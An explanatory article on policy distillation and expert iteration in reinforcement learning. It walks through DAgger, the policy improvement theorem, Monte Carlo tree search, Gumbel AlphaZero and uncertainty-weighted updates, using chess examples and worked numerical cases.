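# Policy distillation and iterated imitation of an improvement operator: how an agent can train on its own improved behaviour

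## Background: policies, values and learning by imitation

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy distillation is a machine learning method that trains one policy, the student, to reproduce the choices of another, the teacher. The student is usually a neural network. In the iterated form, the teacher is the student with something added, such as time to look ahead or several attempts at the same problem. The student trains on the better choices that result, then becomes the core of a new teacher, and the cycle repeats. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named this cycle expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*.

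A chess player can train herself in a similar way. She looks at a position and has a first instinct about which move to play. Then she thinks for twenty minutes, works through the replies, and often settles on a different move. Suppose she drills thousands of positions like this until her first instinct matches the move she chose after long thought. Her instinct is now better, and because it guides which lines she examines, her next twenty minutes of thought should go further too. She has improved without a coach showing her any moves. How strong can she become this way, and what might stall her progress or teach her the wrong moves?

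Anthony and colleagues offer this picture as motivation and do not test it on people, but research on chess players supports part of it. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which players thought aloud for five minutes about each position. Their final moves were better than the first moves they mentioned, and they kept the first move only 45% of the time. In hard positions, the stronger players kept it less than a quarter of the time. Vidulich and Tsang also compared the play of 20 grandmasters at about three minutes a move and at about seven and a half seconds a move. The average loss per move, as measured by a chess program, rose from 0.20 pawns at the slower pace to 0.38 at the faster one.

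A good deal of a strong player's skill is still instinctive. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 63 players positions for five seconds each and asked which side stood better. Differences in playing strength accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. Chassy and colleagues also object that players in the Moxley experiment chose their "first moves" after familiarising themselves with the position, which typically takes a couple of minutes, so these moves were hardly instinctive. If so, the gap between instinct and long thought may be wider than the experiment found. None of this work tests the training step. An engineer can switch off a program's lookahead to measure what the network can do alone, which nobody can do with a grandmaster.

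### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act from rewards. A made-up chess exercise is enough to define its few standard terms.

A state is the situation the agent faces, here a position on the board. An action is a choice available in that state. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. The exercise has two states. In the first, Start, the player can take an undefended pawn, which earns 1 point and ends the exercise, or make a quiet preparatory move, which earns 0 and leads to the second state, Attack. In Attack she can sacrifice a knight, which earns 4 points, or retreat, which earns 0, and the exercise ends either way. Her policy, written π, is her untrained instinct, which is to pick each move with probability one half in both states.

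The discount factor, written γ, is a number that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives one move later counts as 0.9 of a point now. (Real chess gives no points along the way, only a result at the end, and for tasks that are sure to finish researchers usually set γ to 1.)

The value of a state, V(s), is the average total discounted reward that the agent collects if it starts in state s and follows its policy. In Attack the player earns 4 half of the time and 0 the other half, so V(Attack) = 2. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same average for an agent that takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. Grabbing the pawn has Q = 1. The preparing move earns nothing immediately but leads to Attack, so it has Q = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. V(Start) is the average of the two, 1.4. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than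 the policy's average behaviour in that state.

| State | Action | Probability | Q | V of the state | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | grab the pawn | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Start | prepare | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Attack | sacrifice | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Attack | retreat | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Suppose that after long thought she would prepare 90% of the time in Start, and that she trains her instinct to do the same. V(Start) then rises from 1.4 to 1.72. If she also learns to sacrifice 90% of the time in Attack, V(Attack) rises to 3.6, the value of preparing to 3.24, and V(Start) to about 3.02. Most of the gain in Start comes from better play in Attack.

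All these values depend on the player's policy. If a player's instinct finds the sacrifice only one time in five, her V(Attack) is 0.8, the preparing move is worth 0.72, and grabbing the pawn is the better choice. Whether a move is right therefore depends on whether the player knows how to follow it up. The same is true for any agent that learns from its own play, because it measures each action by what it would itself do next. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines an improvement operator as a procedure that turns a policy into one with V at least as high in every state and higher in some, unless the policy was already optimal.

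### KL divergence and the Elo scale

To train an instinct towards a target one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the same actions it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ),

where the sum runs over all the actions. It is zero when p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Let p be the player's choice in Start after long thought (0.9 for preparing, 0.1 for the pawn) and q her instinct (0.5 each). With natural logarithms, KL(p‖q) = 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. When training has moved her instinct to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is down to about 0.04.

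The order of p and q matters. Swapping them in the first calculation changes the result to 0.51. If q gives zero probability to an action that p sometimes takes, KL(p‖q) is infinite. Anthony and colleagues use the divergence as a training loss, the quantity that training reduces. Oren and colleagues use it as a penalty that keeps an updated policy near the old one when the estimates of Q are unreliable.

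KL divergence measures how much two policies differ, and says nothing about which of them plays better. For that, work on board games uses the Elo scale, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

with a draw counting as half a win. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, round to a 75% chance of winning. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The ratings are relative: they come from games within one pool of players, so a Hex program's 1,500 and a chess player's 1,500 have nothing to do with each other.

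Even with a formula, people interpret the same rating gap differently. Vidulich and Tsang recount that Garry Kasparov's performance rating fell from 2,750 to 2,646 when he played several masters at once. Gobet and Simon, who reported the figures, thought the drop was small and concluded that a champion's play is mostly instinct. Their critics pointed out that it would have moved the world's best player down to about 60th place. The formula predicts that Kasparov at 2,750 would score about 65% against himself at 2,646.

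### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains a policy on a teacher's choices instead of on rewards. In the simplest version, the teacher performs the task, and each state is recorded with the action the teacher took there. The policy then learns to predict the action from the state by standard supervised learning, much as an image classifier learns to predict labels from photographs.

A policy's actions decide which states come next, while a program that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next one. If the student makes a small mistake and lands in a state that the teacher never visited, the log contains nothing about that state, so the student is more likely to make another mistake and stray further. This is called distribution shift, because the states that the student meets no longer follow the distribution of the states it trained on.

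Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put numbers on the damage. Let the task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the student disagree with the teacher with probability ε in the states that the teacher visits. Then

cost of student ≤ cost of teacher + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because the student has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability about ε, and each mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, which may number nearly T. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, mistakes that did no lasting harm would add about 0.1 to the cost, while the bound allows 10. This is a worst case, but on some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

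Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The teacher performs the task, and the student trains on the teacher's states and actions.
2. The student performs the task and goes wrong in its own ways.
3. For every state that the student reached, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, the student trains again on the whole collection, and the procedure returns to step 2.

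After the last round, DAgger keeps whichever round's student did best in validation. The teacher may also share control during the early rounds, when the student still makes so many mistakes that it mostly visits irrelevant states. For the chess player, DAgger is like a coach who reviews her games with her instead of showing her his own.

The guarantee improves from T²ε to roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards, and ε is now the error of the best available student over all the states collected. If the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of plain copying. Chess has many mistakes of both kinds. The error ε is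 small only if a single student of the chosen type can fit the teacher's answers in all the collected states.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the steering, and the student was a linear controller. Under plain copying, more laps of data brought no improvement, because the person's laps were nearly alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

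The second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., used a planning program as the teacher instead of a human. The planner was near-optimal because it had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each action would lead to, while the student saw only features of the screen. Under plain copying, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because the planner always jumped well before reaching it, so the log had no example of getting free. With DAgger, the student encountered these situations, was given the planner's choice of action in them and learned to get out. In the best setting, it covered about 3,030 units on stages that averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units in length.

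Such a teacher also suits DAgger in practice, because the method needs a teacher that can say what to do in any state on request, including states reached through bad decisions. This is tedious work for a person, but a program needs only computing time to do it.

Anthony and colleagues used DAgger to train a network to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. The teacher was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations and spends most simulations on the moves that look best. They trained the network on 100,000 of the teacher's moves, then added three batches of 100,000 from positions reached by the network's own play. The added data made the network 120 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against its earlier self. The experiment did not separate the effect of better-chosen positions from the effect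 of having four times the data. Playing without any search, the final network won 87 of 162 games, or about half, against the search it had copied. DAgger has no way to improve the network much further, because the teacher stays the same in every round.

### Five kinds of human input

A system that learns from a program instead of a person can still depend on people in at least five ways, which reports of learning "from scratch" tend to conflate.

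- Demonstrations are records of people doing the task, which the student trains to imitate. DeepMind (2017), the laboratory behind the Go program AlphaGo, reported that the early versions first trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. Its successor AlphaGo Zero skipped that step and began from random play.
- Rules or a simulator determine which actions are legal and what follows from them. Without these a search has nothing to look ahead through.
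- A reward or an automatic check marks an attempt as good or bad, as the score of a finished game does, or a proof checker, or a set of tests for a computer program. A person decided at some point what should count as success.
- Reference answers are known solutions to particular problems, for instance the final number in a mathematics exercise, which people or programs use to judge or guide an attempt. A worked solution belongs here as long as it serves for comparison or as a hint. Once the student trains to reproduce it, it is a demonstration.
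- A network pretrained on human text brings along whatever it picked up from that text before the loop begins.

Taken strictly, the phrase "without human demonstrations" excludes only the demonstrations, so a system described this way may still have used any of the other four. The later sections examine which of them each system used.

AlphaGo Zero shows how little human knowledge a program can need, though it still used some, which Silver and colleagues list in their paper. The program had the complete rules of Go, both for simulating moves and for scoring. Its input had the shape of the 19 × 19 board, and its training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. The team also had to choose a scoring convention. The usual human rules do not give a well-defined score if play stops before the borders of the territories are settled, so the team used Tromp-Taylor scoring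 for training and Chinese rules for the tournament games.

Pretraining on text is the hardest of the five to classify. Human text includes many records of people working through problems, and a network trained to predict that text is imitating them, although nobody wrote it as a lesson for the network. A language model that then improves by practising on its own answers may use no demonstrations during practice, but it has already seen a very large number of them in pretraining.

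## What makes the teacher better than the student

A student that copies its teacher perfectly is only as good as the teacher, so all the progress in expert iteration must come from the step that builds the teacher out of the student. We only assumed that the chess player finds better moves in twenty minutes of thought than by instinct. For a program, we can state the claim exactly, and we can prove it if the program has correct values for its moves. It usually doesn't, and much of the design of modern search methods is a response to that.

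### Two meanings of "better"

Oren and colleagues distinguish two easily confused definitions. Here π is the old policy, π′ is the new one, and V_π and V_π′ are their values.

In symbols, the definition of an improvement operator given earlier requires, unless π is already optimal, that

V_π′(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s, and V_π′(s) > V_π(s) in at least one.

A greedification operator takes a policy together with a table Q, which holds a number for every action in every state. It returns a policy π′ with

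Σ π′(a|s) · Q(s, a) ≥ Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a) in every state s,

where the sums run over the actions. The inequality must be strict in at least one state, unless π already plays only the actions with the highest numbers.

The table may contain any numbers, right or wrong, so a program can use multiplication and addition to confirm that it has greedified a policy, without playing any games. Whether the new policy also earns more in the game depends on how good the numbers were.

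### The policy improvement theorem

Suppose the numbers are exact, so that the table holds the old policy's true action values, Q_π(s, a). Then greedification guarantees improvement, and the proof takes a few lines. The average of Q_π under the old policy is V_π, so greedification means that

V_π(s) ≤ Σ π′(a|s) · Q_π(s, a).

The right-hand side is what the agent earns if it makes one move with the new policy and then goes back to the old one. Let r₁ be the reward for that move and s₂ the state it leads to, and average over the new policy's moves:

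V_π(s) ≤ average of [ r₁ + γ V_π(s₂) ]

≤ average of [ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² V_π(s₃) ]

≤ average of [ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ V_π(s₄) ], and so on.

Each new line applies the same inequality one state later, so the old policy takes over later each time. Its contribution eventually vanishes, either because the game ends or because the powers of γ shrink it to zero. This leaves V_π′(s), the total reward of an agent that uses the new policy throughout. The new policy is therefore at least as good in every state, and strictly better in any state where the first inequality was strict.

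If the action with the largest Q_π(s, a) brings no strict gain over V_π(s) in any state, then V_π(s) equals max_a Q_π(s, a) in every state, which is Bellman's optimality equation. With discounting, only the optimal values satisfy this equation, so π is already optimal.

In the chess exercise, the greedy policy prepares and then sacrifices. It earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from Start, twice what preparing was worth when the player followed instinct and chose the sacrifice only half the time.

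Her instinct did not favour the good moves, so the new policy's preference for them came from the Q-values, which reflect the game's payoffs of 4 points for the sacrifice and 0 for the retreat.

### Greedy and softened updates

The greedy operator puts all the probability on the action with the highest Q-value. No other choice does better in a single improvement step if the Q-values are exact, but when they are estimates, one overestimated value can put all the probability on a worse action.

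A gentler operator multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that grows with its Q-value:

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( Q(s, a) / η ),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. The number η sets the caution of the update. As η approaches zero the new policy approaches the greedy one, and for very large η the policy hardly changes. The formula is also the exact solution of a trade-off, because it maximises the average Q-value minus η times the KL divergence KL(π′‖π) from the old policy.

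Suppose a policy plays three moves with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the moves have Q-values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The average value is 0.36. With η = 0.5, the factors exp(Q/η) are exp(0.4), exp(1) and exp(1.8), or about 1.49, 2.72 and 6.05. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.895, 0.815 and 0.605, and dividing these by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. The new policy's average value is 0.49.

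Now suppose the estimate for the third move was wrong and the move loses outright, so its true value is 0. The program makes the same update, since it uses only the estimates, but the result is different.

| Policy | Probabilities | Value if the third move is worth 0.9 | Value if it is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Softened, η = 0.5 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
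| Greedy | 0, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

Both updates satisfy the definition of greedification, and both make the player worse if the third move loses. An operator improves a policy only to the extent that its evaluations are right, but they don't have to be perfect. The third move's estimated value is 0.9, but the softened update helps as long as the true value is above about 0.10, while the greedy update helps only if it is above 0.30.

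Errors do more harm than their average size suggests, because these operators move probability towards the moves with the highest estimates. If ten moves are equally good and each estimate has some random error, the move with the highest estimate is almost certainly one the program overrates. Oren and colleagues describe the same winner's curse inside tree search, where a move often collects many visits partly because its early estimates happened to be high.

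The softened operator multiplies each move's old probability by a factor, so a move with zero probability stays at zero however good it is. Neural networks rarely output exact zeros, but a move with a probability of one in a million needs an enormous factor, or many rounds, before the policy is likely to play it.

### Looking more than one move ahead

A single greedy step values each move by what the old policy would do next, so grabbing the pawn was the better choice for the chess player who rarely found the sacrifice. If she works through both moves before deciding, she sees that preparing and then sacrificing earns 3.6.

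Oren and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their agent plans optimally within a set of states and uses the old policy's exact value for any state it reaches outside the set. From every state in the set, the resulting policy earns at least as much as taking one greedy step and then following the old policy.

One greedy step can stop far short of the best policy. Suppose an agent has only one state, where it can stop for 0 points, stop for 10, or collect 9 and stay. If the old policy always stops for 0, staying has a Q-value of 9 and stopping for 10 has a Q-value of 10, so the greedy agent takes the 10. This improves on the old policy, but with γ = 0.9, staying forever would have earned 90. In a second round of the same procedure, staying is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, so the agent chooses to stay. Lookahead can therefore achieve in one round what takes several rounds of single greedy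 steps.

Lookahead requires a way to predict what follows from a move. In board games, the rules provide this. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, instead searches using a learned model that predicts the consequences of its actions, so its lookahead can suffer from errors in the model as well as in the value estimates.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Chess and Go have too many continuations for a program to examine them all. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of positions from the current position and chooses where to look next before each simulation. For every action in every position of the tree, it stores the network's probability for that action, the number of simulations that have tried it, and a running estimate of its Q-value. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens in one simulation.

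1. Selection: starting from the root, the program takes the action with the highest score, moves to the position it leads to, and repeats this until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds one new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the value of the new position. Older versions of MCTS play the game out with random moves instead and use the result.
4. Backup: the program carries this value back along the path to the root, updating the Q-value of every action on the way and adding one to its count. In a game for two players the value changes sign at each move, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.

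When the simulations run out, the visit counts at the root become the improved policy. A move that received 30% of the visits gets a probability of 0.3.

AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, selects the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · π(a|s) · √N / (1 + n(s, a)).

Here n(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken action a from position s, N is the total over all actions from s, and c is a constant. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favours moves to which the network assigns high probability and which the search has seldom tried. For a given move, this term grows slowly while the search tries other moves, because N rises and n(s, a) does not, and it drops each time the search picks that move.

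As an example, the formula can be applied to the three moves worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. We assume that every evaluation is exact, c = 1, an untried move has a Q-value of 0, and the first simulation goes to the move that the network's own policy makes most likely. That policy has an expected value of 0.36.

| Simulations | Visits to each move | Value of the policy made from the visits |
|---|---|---|
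| 4 | 3, 1, 0 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 3, 5, 0 | 0.39 |
| 33 | 9, 24, 0 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 9, 24, 17 | 0.58 |

The best move has a prior probability of 0.1, and the search first tries it on the 34th simulation. Every simulation from then up to the 50th visits that move. With six simulations or fewer, the search returns a policy worse than the one it started from, even though every evaluation was correct. To improve the policy, the search therefore has to try the right moves as well as evaluate them correctly, and then turn what it finds into a policy without losing too much of it.

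### Visit counts as an approximate optimum

The designers of AlphaZero arrived at the selection formula by hand, and for some years it was unclear why visit counts should make a good policy at all. Grill and colleagues found that the formula steers the counts towards the solution of an optimisation problem much like the one behind the softened operator. Let A be the number of actions. The visit counts approximate the policy y that maximises

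Σ y(a) · Q(s, a) − λ · KL(π‖y), with λ = c · √N / (A + N).

The search balances high Q-values against staying close to the network's policy. Once the simulations outnumber the actions, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the Q-values count for more as the search runs more simulations. In the three-move example, λ is 0.29 after 4 simulations and 0.13 after 50.

The KL divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in the softened operator, so the solution is y(a) = λ · π(a|s) / (α − Q(s, a)), where α makes the probabilities sum to one. The softened operator multiplies π(a|s) by an exponential instead. Both forms raise the probability of good moves and keep every move that the network gave some probability.

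How closely do the counts follow this optimum? Each simulation adds one visit to an action whose share is at or below its optimal probability, so the counts keep filling in where they fall short. If the optimum stays put during the search, then after N simulations the gap for any single action is at most

(A − 1) / (A + N).

Grill and colleagues add one visit to every action's count to avoid dividing by zero. A full-size Go board has 361 points, and a player can also pass, so A = 362. With 1,600 simulations, the gap is at most 0.18. With 50, the bound is 0.88, which guarantees almost nothing, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. These are worst cases, and the gap is usually much smaller when a trained network gives nearly all its probability to a handful of moves.

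In a real search, however, the optimum shifts whenever the Q-values change. After 50 simulations in the three-move example, the formula gives the exact optimum as 0.11, 0.10 and 0.79, while the adjusted visit counts give 0.19, 0.47 and 0.34. The gap for the third move is 0.45, more than ten times the bound of 0.04 for a fixed optimum. The gap is this large because the search discovered the third move late, after 33 visits had gone to the other two.

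Grill and colleagues give this delay as one of three reasons why visit counts work poorly when the search runs few simulations. Another is that the counts are coarse, since five simulations can only produce probabilities in steps of one fifth. The last is that the counts give no information about moves the search never tried, and a move with a low prior may need a very large number of simulations before its first visit.

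They then replaced the counts with the exact optimum, both inside the search and in the policy it returns, in a scaled-down version of MuZero. The benefit depended on the task and the number of simulations per move. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the altered program did far better than the original with 5 simulations per move, but the two reached comparable scores from about 24 simulations on. At 50 simulations, the remaining advantage came mostly from using the optimum inside the search, where positions deep in the tree still have few visits. On four simulated robot tasks, the altered program's final score was clearly higher only in Walker Run, at 644 against 533. In the other three, both programs scored around 900, within 16 points of each other.

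If MCTS is an approximate way of solving a regularised optimisation problem, the tree may be unnecessary. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) combined a regularised policy update with training the network to predict the consequences of actions, and matched MuZero's scores on Atari without deep search. Its agent acts directly with its policy network. Atari games are very different from chess, where one overlooked reply can decide the game, so this result is weak evidence of how well a chess program could play without a tree.

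### Gumbel AlphaZero

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that, as in the three-move example, AlphaZero may not improve its policy if the search leaves some actions at the root unvisited. Trying every action takes too much computation when there are hundreds of them. Their Gumbel AlphaZero instead draws a few candidate moves at random from the network's policy, compares them fairly, and plays the winner.

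The method is named after the Gumbel distribution. If a program draws a separate Gumbel random number g(a) for each action and adds it to log π(a|s), the action with the highest sum is a random draw from the policy. The k actions with the highest sums are k draws from the policy without replacement.

1. It adds the random numbers to the log-probabilities and keeps the k highest actions as candidates.
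2. It gives each candidate the same number of simulations.
3. It scores each candidate by g(a) + log π(a|s) + σ(Q(s, a)), where σ is a function that rises with the Q-value, and drops the lower-scoring half.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the survivors until one action is left, and plays that action.

For example, the agent in *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) designs chemical plants. It chooses distillation columns, solvents and recycling loops to separate liquids that ordinary distillation cannot. For each decision, it starts with 16 candidates and has 200 simulations.

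| Candidates left | Simulations for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 | 28 | 56 |

By the end, the two finalists have had 49 simulations each, and the first candidates to drop out have had 3. AlphaZero's formula is designed to make each simulation a promising one. *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that halving is meant instead to make the final choice a good one. This suits a search at the root, where simulating a bad move only uses computing time.

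The guarantee follows from comparing two actions. Let a₀ be the candidate with the highest g(a) + log π(a|s), the move the old policy would have drawn. Let a₁ be the candidate with the highest score once σ(Q) is added. Since a₀ scores at least as high as a₁ without σ(Q), and a₁ scores at least as high as a₀ with it, σ(Q) must be at least as large for a₁ as for a₀. Because σ rises with Q, Q(s, a₁) ≥ Q(s, a₀). This holds for every draw of the random numbers, so it also holds on average. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) writes the result as an inequality, with the expected Q-value of the move the search picks at least as large as that of a move drawn from the old policy.

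The argument does not require a large budget. *MiniZero* (2023) describes the smallest case, in which each candidate gets one simulation. With two candidates from the three-move example, exact values and a strong weight on Q, the program plays the better of two different draws, which earns about 0.62 on average. Ordinary AlphaZero uses both simulations on the most likely move and yields a policy worth 0.2.

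The inequality concerns the program's estimated Q-values, and *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* states that the policy improves if the estimates at the root are accurate. If all three moves are candidates and the third, a losing move, has a false estimate of 0.9, Gumbel AlphaZero will play it almost every time. The method corrects the harm a small search budget does to the policy, but not the harm from wrong values.

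In the chemical plant program, a simulator provides part of the protection against wrong values. Some recycling loops prevent the simulated plant from settling into a steady state. When the search reaches such a plant, the program deletes that branch of the tree and continues from the last workable design, so the failure counts against the choice whatever the network estimated. After a few simulations, the agent no longer picks an impossible loop. Chess has the same kind of protection near the end of a game, where the search reaches checkmate and can use the actual result. In an opening position, practically all the values come from the network.

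### Giving less weight to uncertain values

After the search, Gumbel AlphaZero computes its improved policy with the softened operator. Moves that the search did not try have no Q-value, so the program gives them all the same prediction of the position's overall value. The weight on the Q-values, 1/η, rises with the number of visits to the most visited move. This is sensible for the most visited move, which has had many simulations, but the same weight also applies to a move with a single visit.

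Oren and colleagues propose an operator that sets the weight separately for each action:

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( w(s, a) · A(s, a) / β ), with w(s, a) = τ² / (τ² + σ²(s, a)).

Here A(s, a) is the estimated advantage, σ²(s, a) is the variance of its error, τ² is the expected variance of the true advantages, and β corresponds to η. When an estimate is certain, w is 1 and the formula reduces to the softened operator. As the uncertainty grows, w falls towards zero and the evidence for or against that action has less effect.

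In the three-move example, the estimated advantages are −0.16, 0.14 and 0.54. Suppose only the third Q-value is uncertain, enough that its weight drops to 0.1. The other two weights are 0.9 rather than 1 because each advantage compares a move with an average that includes the third move. With β = 0.5, the new policy is about 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12. If the third move is worth 0.9, the average value rises from 0.36 to 0.40, compared with 0.49 under the softened operator. If it is worth 0, the average value rises from 0.27 to 0.30, whereas the softened operator lowered it.

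The formula needs advantages because it fails with plain Q-values. Oren and colleagues give an example with two actions worth 1 and 2, weights of 10 and 1, and an old policy of 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying the weights by the Q-values moves more than 99% of the probability to the worse action, because its weight is larger. With advantages, the worse action's exponent is negative, so its large weight lowers its probability.

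To use the operator in tree search, Oren and colleagues assume that the variance of a Q-value is inversely proportional to its number of visits, as it would be for an average of independent samples. They trained programs on 9×9 Go with 64 simulations per move, fewer than the 82 possible actions, and repeated each training run five times. After 34 million frames of play, the program with the new operator was on average 107.8 Elo points stronger than standard Gumbel AlphaZero, which corresponds to an expected score of about 65%.

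In another experiment, the network had an extra output that predicted a separate Q-value for every action, so moves the search did not try no longer shared one estimate. These predictions carry more information but are noisier. Standard Gumbel AlphaZero became weaker with them, while the program with the new operator became stronger and extended its lead to 277 points, an expected score of about 83%. This fits the explanation that the new operator helps by discounting noise, although five runs per program on a small board are modest evidence.

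The chess result comes from a narrower experiment. Oren and colleagues compared search methods on one network that standard Gumbel AlphaZero had trained with the extra output, rather than training chess programs with the new operator. They tested budgets of 8, 24, 64, 128 and 256 simulations. The new operator with separate Q-values was the strongest at every budget in both chess and 9×9 Go. Without them, it matched or beat the standard operator at most budgets, but not at 8 and 24. The researchers had tuned the new operator's two constants at 64 simulations in 9×9 Go and left the standard program's settings unchanged, so the choice of constants may account for part of these differences, in either direction.

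The operator cannot correct systematic errors in the network's value estimates. Dividing the variance by the number of visits makes sense if errors are random and cancel out over many simulations. But if the network overrates a whole type of position, such as an attack that looks dangerous and leads nowhere, every simulation that ends in such a position repeats the mistake. More visits then reduce the calculated variance but not the error. Oren and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem on 20 small mazes by replacing exact values with estimates that were both noisy and systematically off. Their operator still did better than the greedy and softened ones, but its lead was smaller than with purely random errors and no longer widened as the noise increased.

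## Copying the teacher into the student

A search that runs thousands of simulations per move is too slow to use inside another search. Distillation trains the student network to reproduce the search's choices in a single forward pass, so that the next search can start from them. The next search starts without any improvements the student didn't learn.

A network with a fixed number of parameters usually can't represent the teacher's policy exactly. Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, therefore split a round of training into two operators. The improvement operator I turns the policy π into a better one, Iπ. The projection operator P then finds the policy closest to Iπ that the network can represent, so the new student is P(Iπ). *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) points out that the softened operator from the previous section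 is one choice of I.

Projection can destroy the whole gain. Suppose a student network cannot tell two equally common positions apart. Attacking earns 1 point and defending earns 0 in one position, and the rewards are swapped in the other. A search chooses correctly in both and earns 1 point every time, but the student can average at most 0.5, the same as choosing at random. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a modest improvement the student can copy may be worth more than a large one it cannot.

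They also prove a condition under which some of the gain survives. Their operator multiplies each action's old probability by its Q-value and rescales, and it needs all the Q-values to be positive. Let μ be the old policy, V its value, t(a) = μ(a)Q(a)/V the teacher, and π the new student. In a task with a single state, the student's gain over the old policy is

Σ μ(a)Q(a) · ( π(a)/μ(a) − 1 ) ≥ Σ μ(a)Q(a) · log( π(a)/μ(a) ) = V · [ KL(t‖μ) − KL(t‖π) ],

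because x − 1 is never smaller than log x. The student is therefore better than the old policy whenever it is closer to the teacher than the old policy was. It doesn't have to match the teacher.

In the three-move example, this operator gives a teacher with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. The teacher's value is 0.50, compared with 0.36 for the old policy. A student that only partly matches the teacher, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, has reduced the divergence from 0.17 to 0.03. The formula guarantees a value of at least 0.41 for this student, and its actual value is 0.44.

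In a task with many states, the condition applies to an average over states, weighted by each state's value and by how often the old policy visits it. The student can get worse in some states if it gains enough in others. The Q-values also have to be correct, as in the policy improvement theorem.

### Three uses of policy distillation

The term "distillation" comes from work on compressing image and speech classifiers. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to policies. Their teachers were deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to predict the Q-value of every action from an Atari game's screen. People have since used the name for three procedures that share little beyond the training step.

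In compression, a small student copies a large, fixed teacher. Rusu and colleagues trained students of several sizes on ten games. Students with a quarter of the teacher's parameters averaged 108% of the teacher's score, those with a fifteenth averaged 102%, and the smallest, with about 4% of the parameters, averaged 84%.

Copying can also merge several teachers into one student. A single network that copied three game-specific teachers averaged 117% of their scores, while a network of similar size that learned the same three games directly by Q-learning reached 84%. With ten games and a student four times the size of one teacher, the average fell to 89%. Results ranged from 155% of the teacher's score on Seaquest to 32% on Space Invaders. The three-game student shared about 90% of its parameters across all the games and had separate output layers for each. *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to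 Lifelong Learning in Minecraft* (2016) also gives each teacher a separate output layer.

The third use is in expert iteration, where the student copies a teacher built from the student itself. Only this use can be repeated for gain, because a better student gives the search a better starting point, so there may be something new to copy in the next round. In compression and merging, copying does not improve the original teachers, so a second round gives the student nothing new to learn. A compressed student would not improve by copying itself either, because the target would equal its own output and the training loss would already be zero.

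Some of Rusu and colleagues' student networks outperformed their teachers, which seems to contradict this. The researchers attribute the improvement to a regularising effect of distillation. Q-learning leaves noise in the teacher's estimates of action values, and a student that has to fit many states at once may smooth some of it out. But the students received no rewards, so training gave them no new information about which actions were good.

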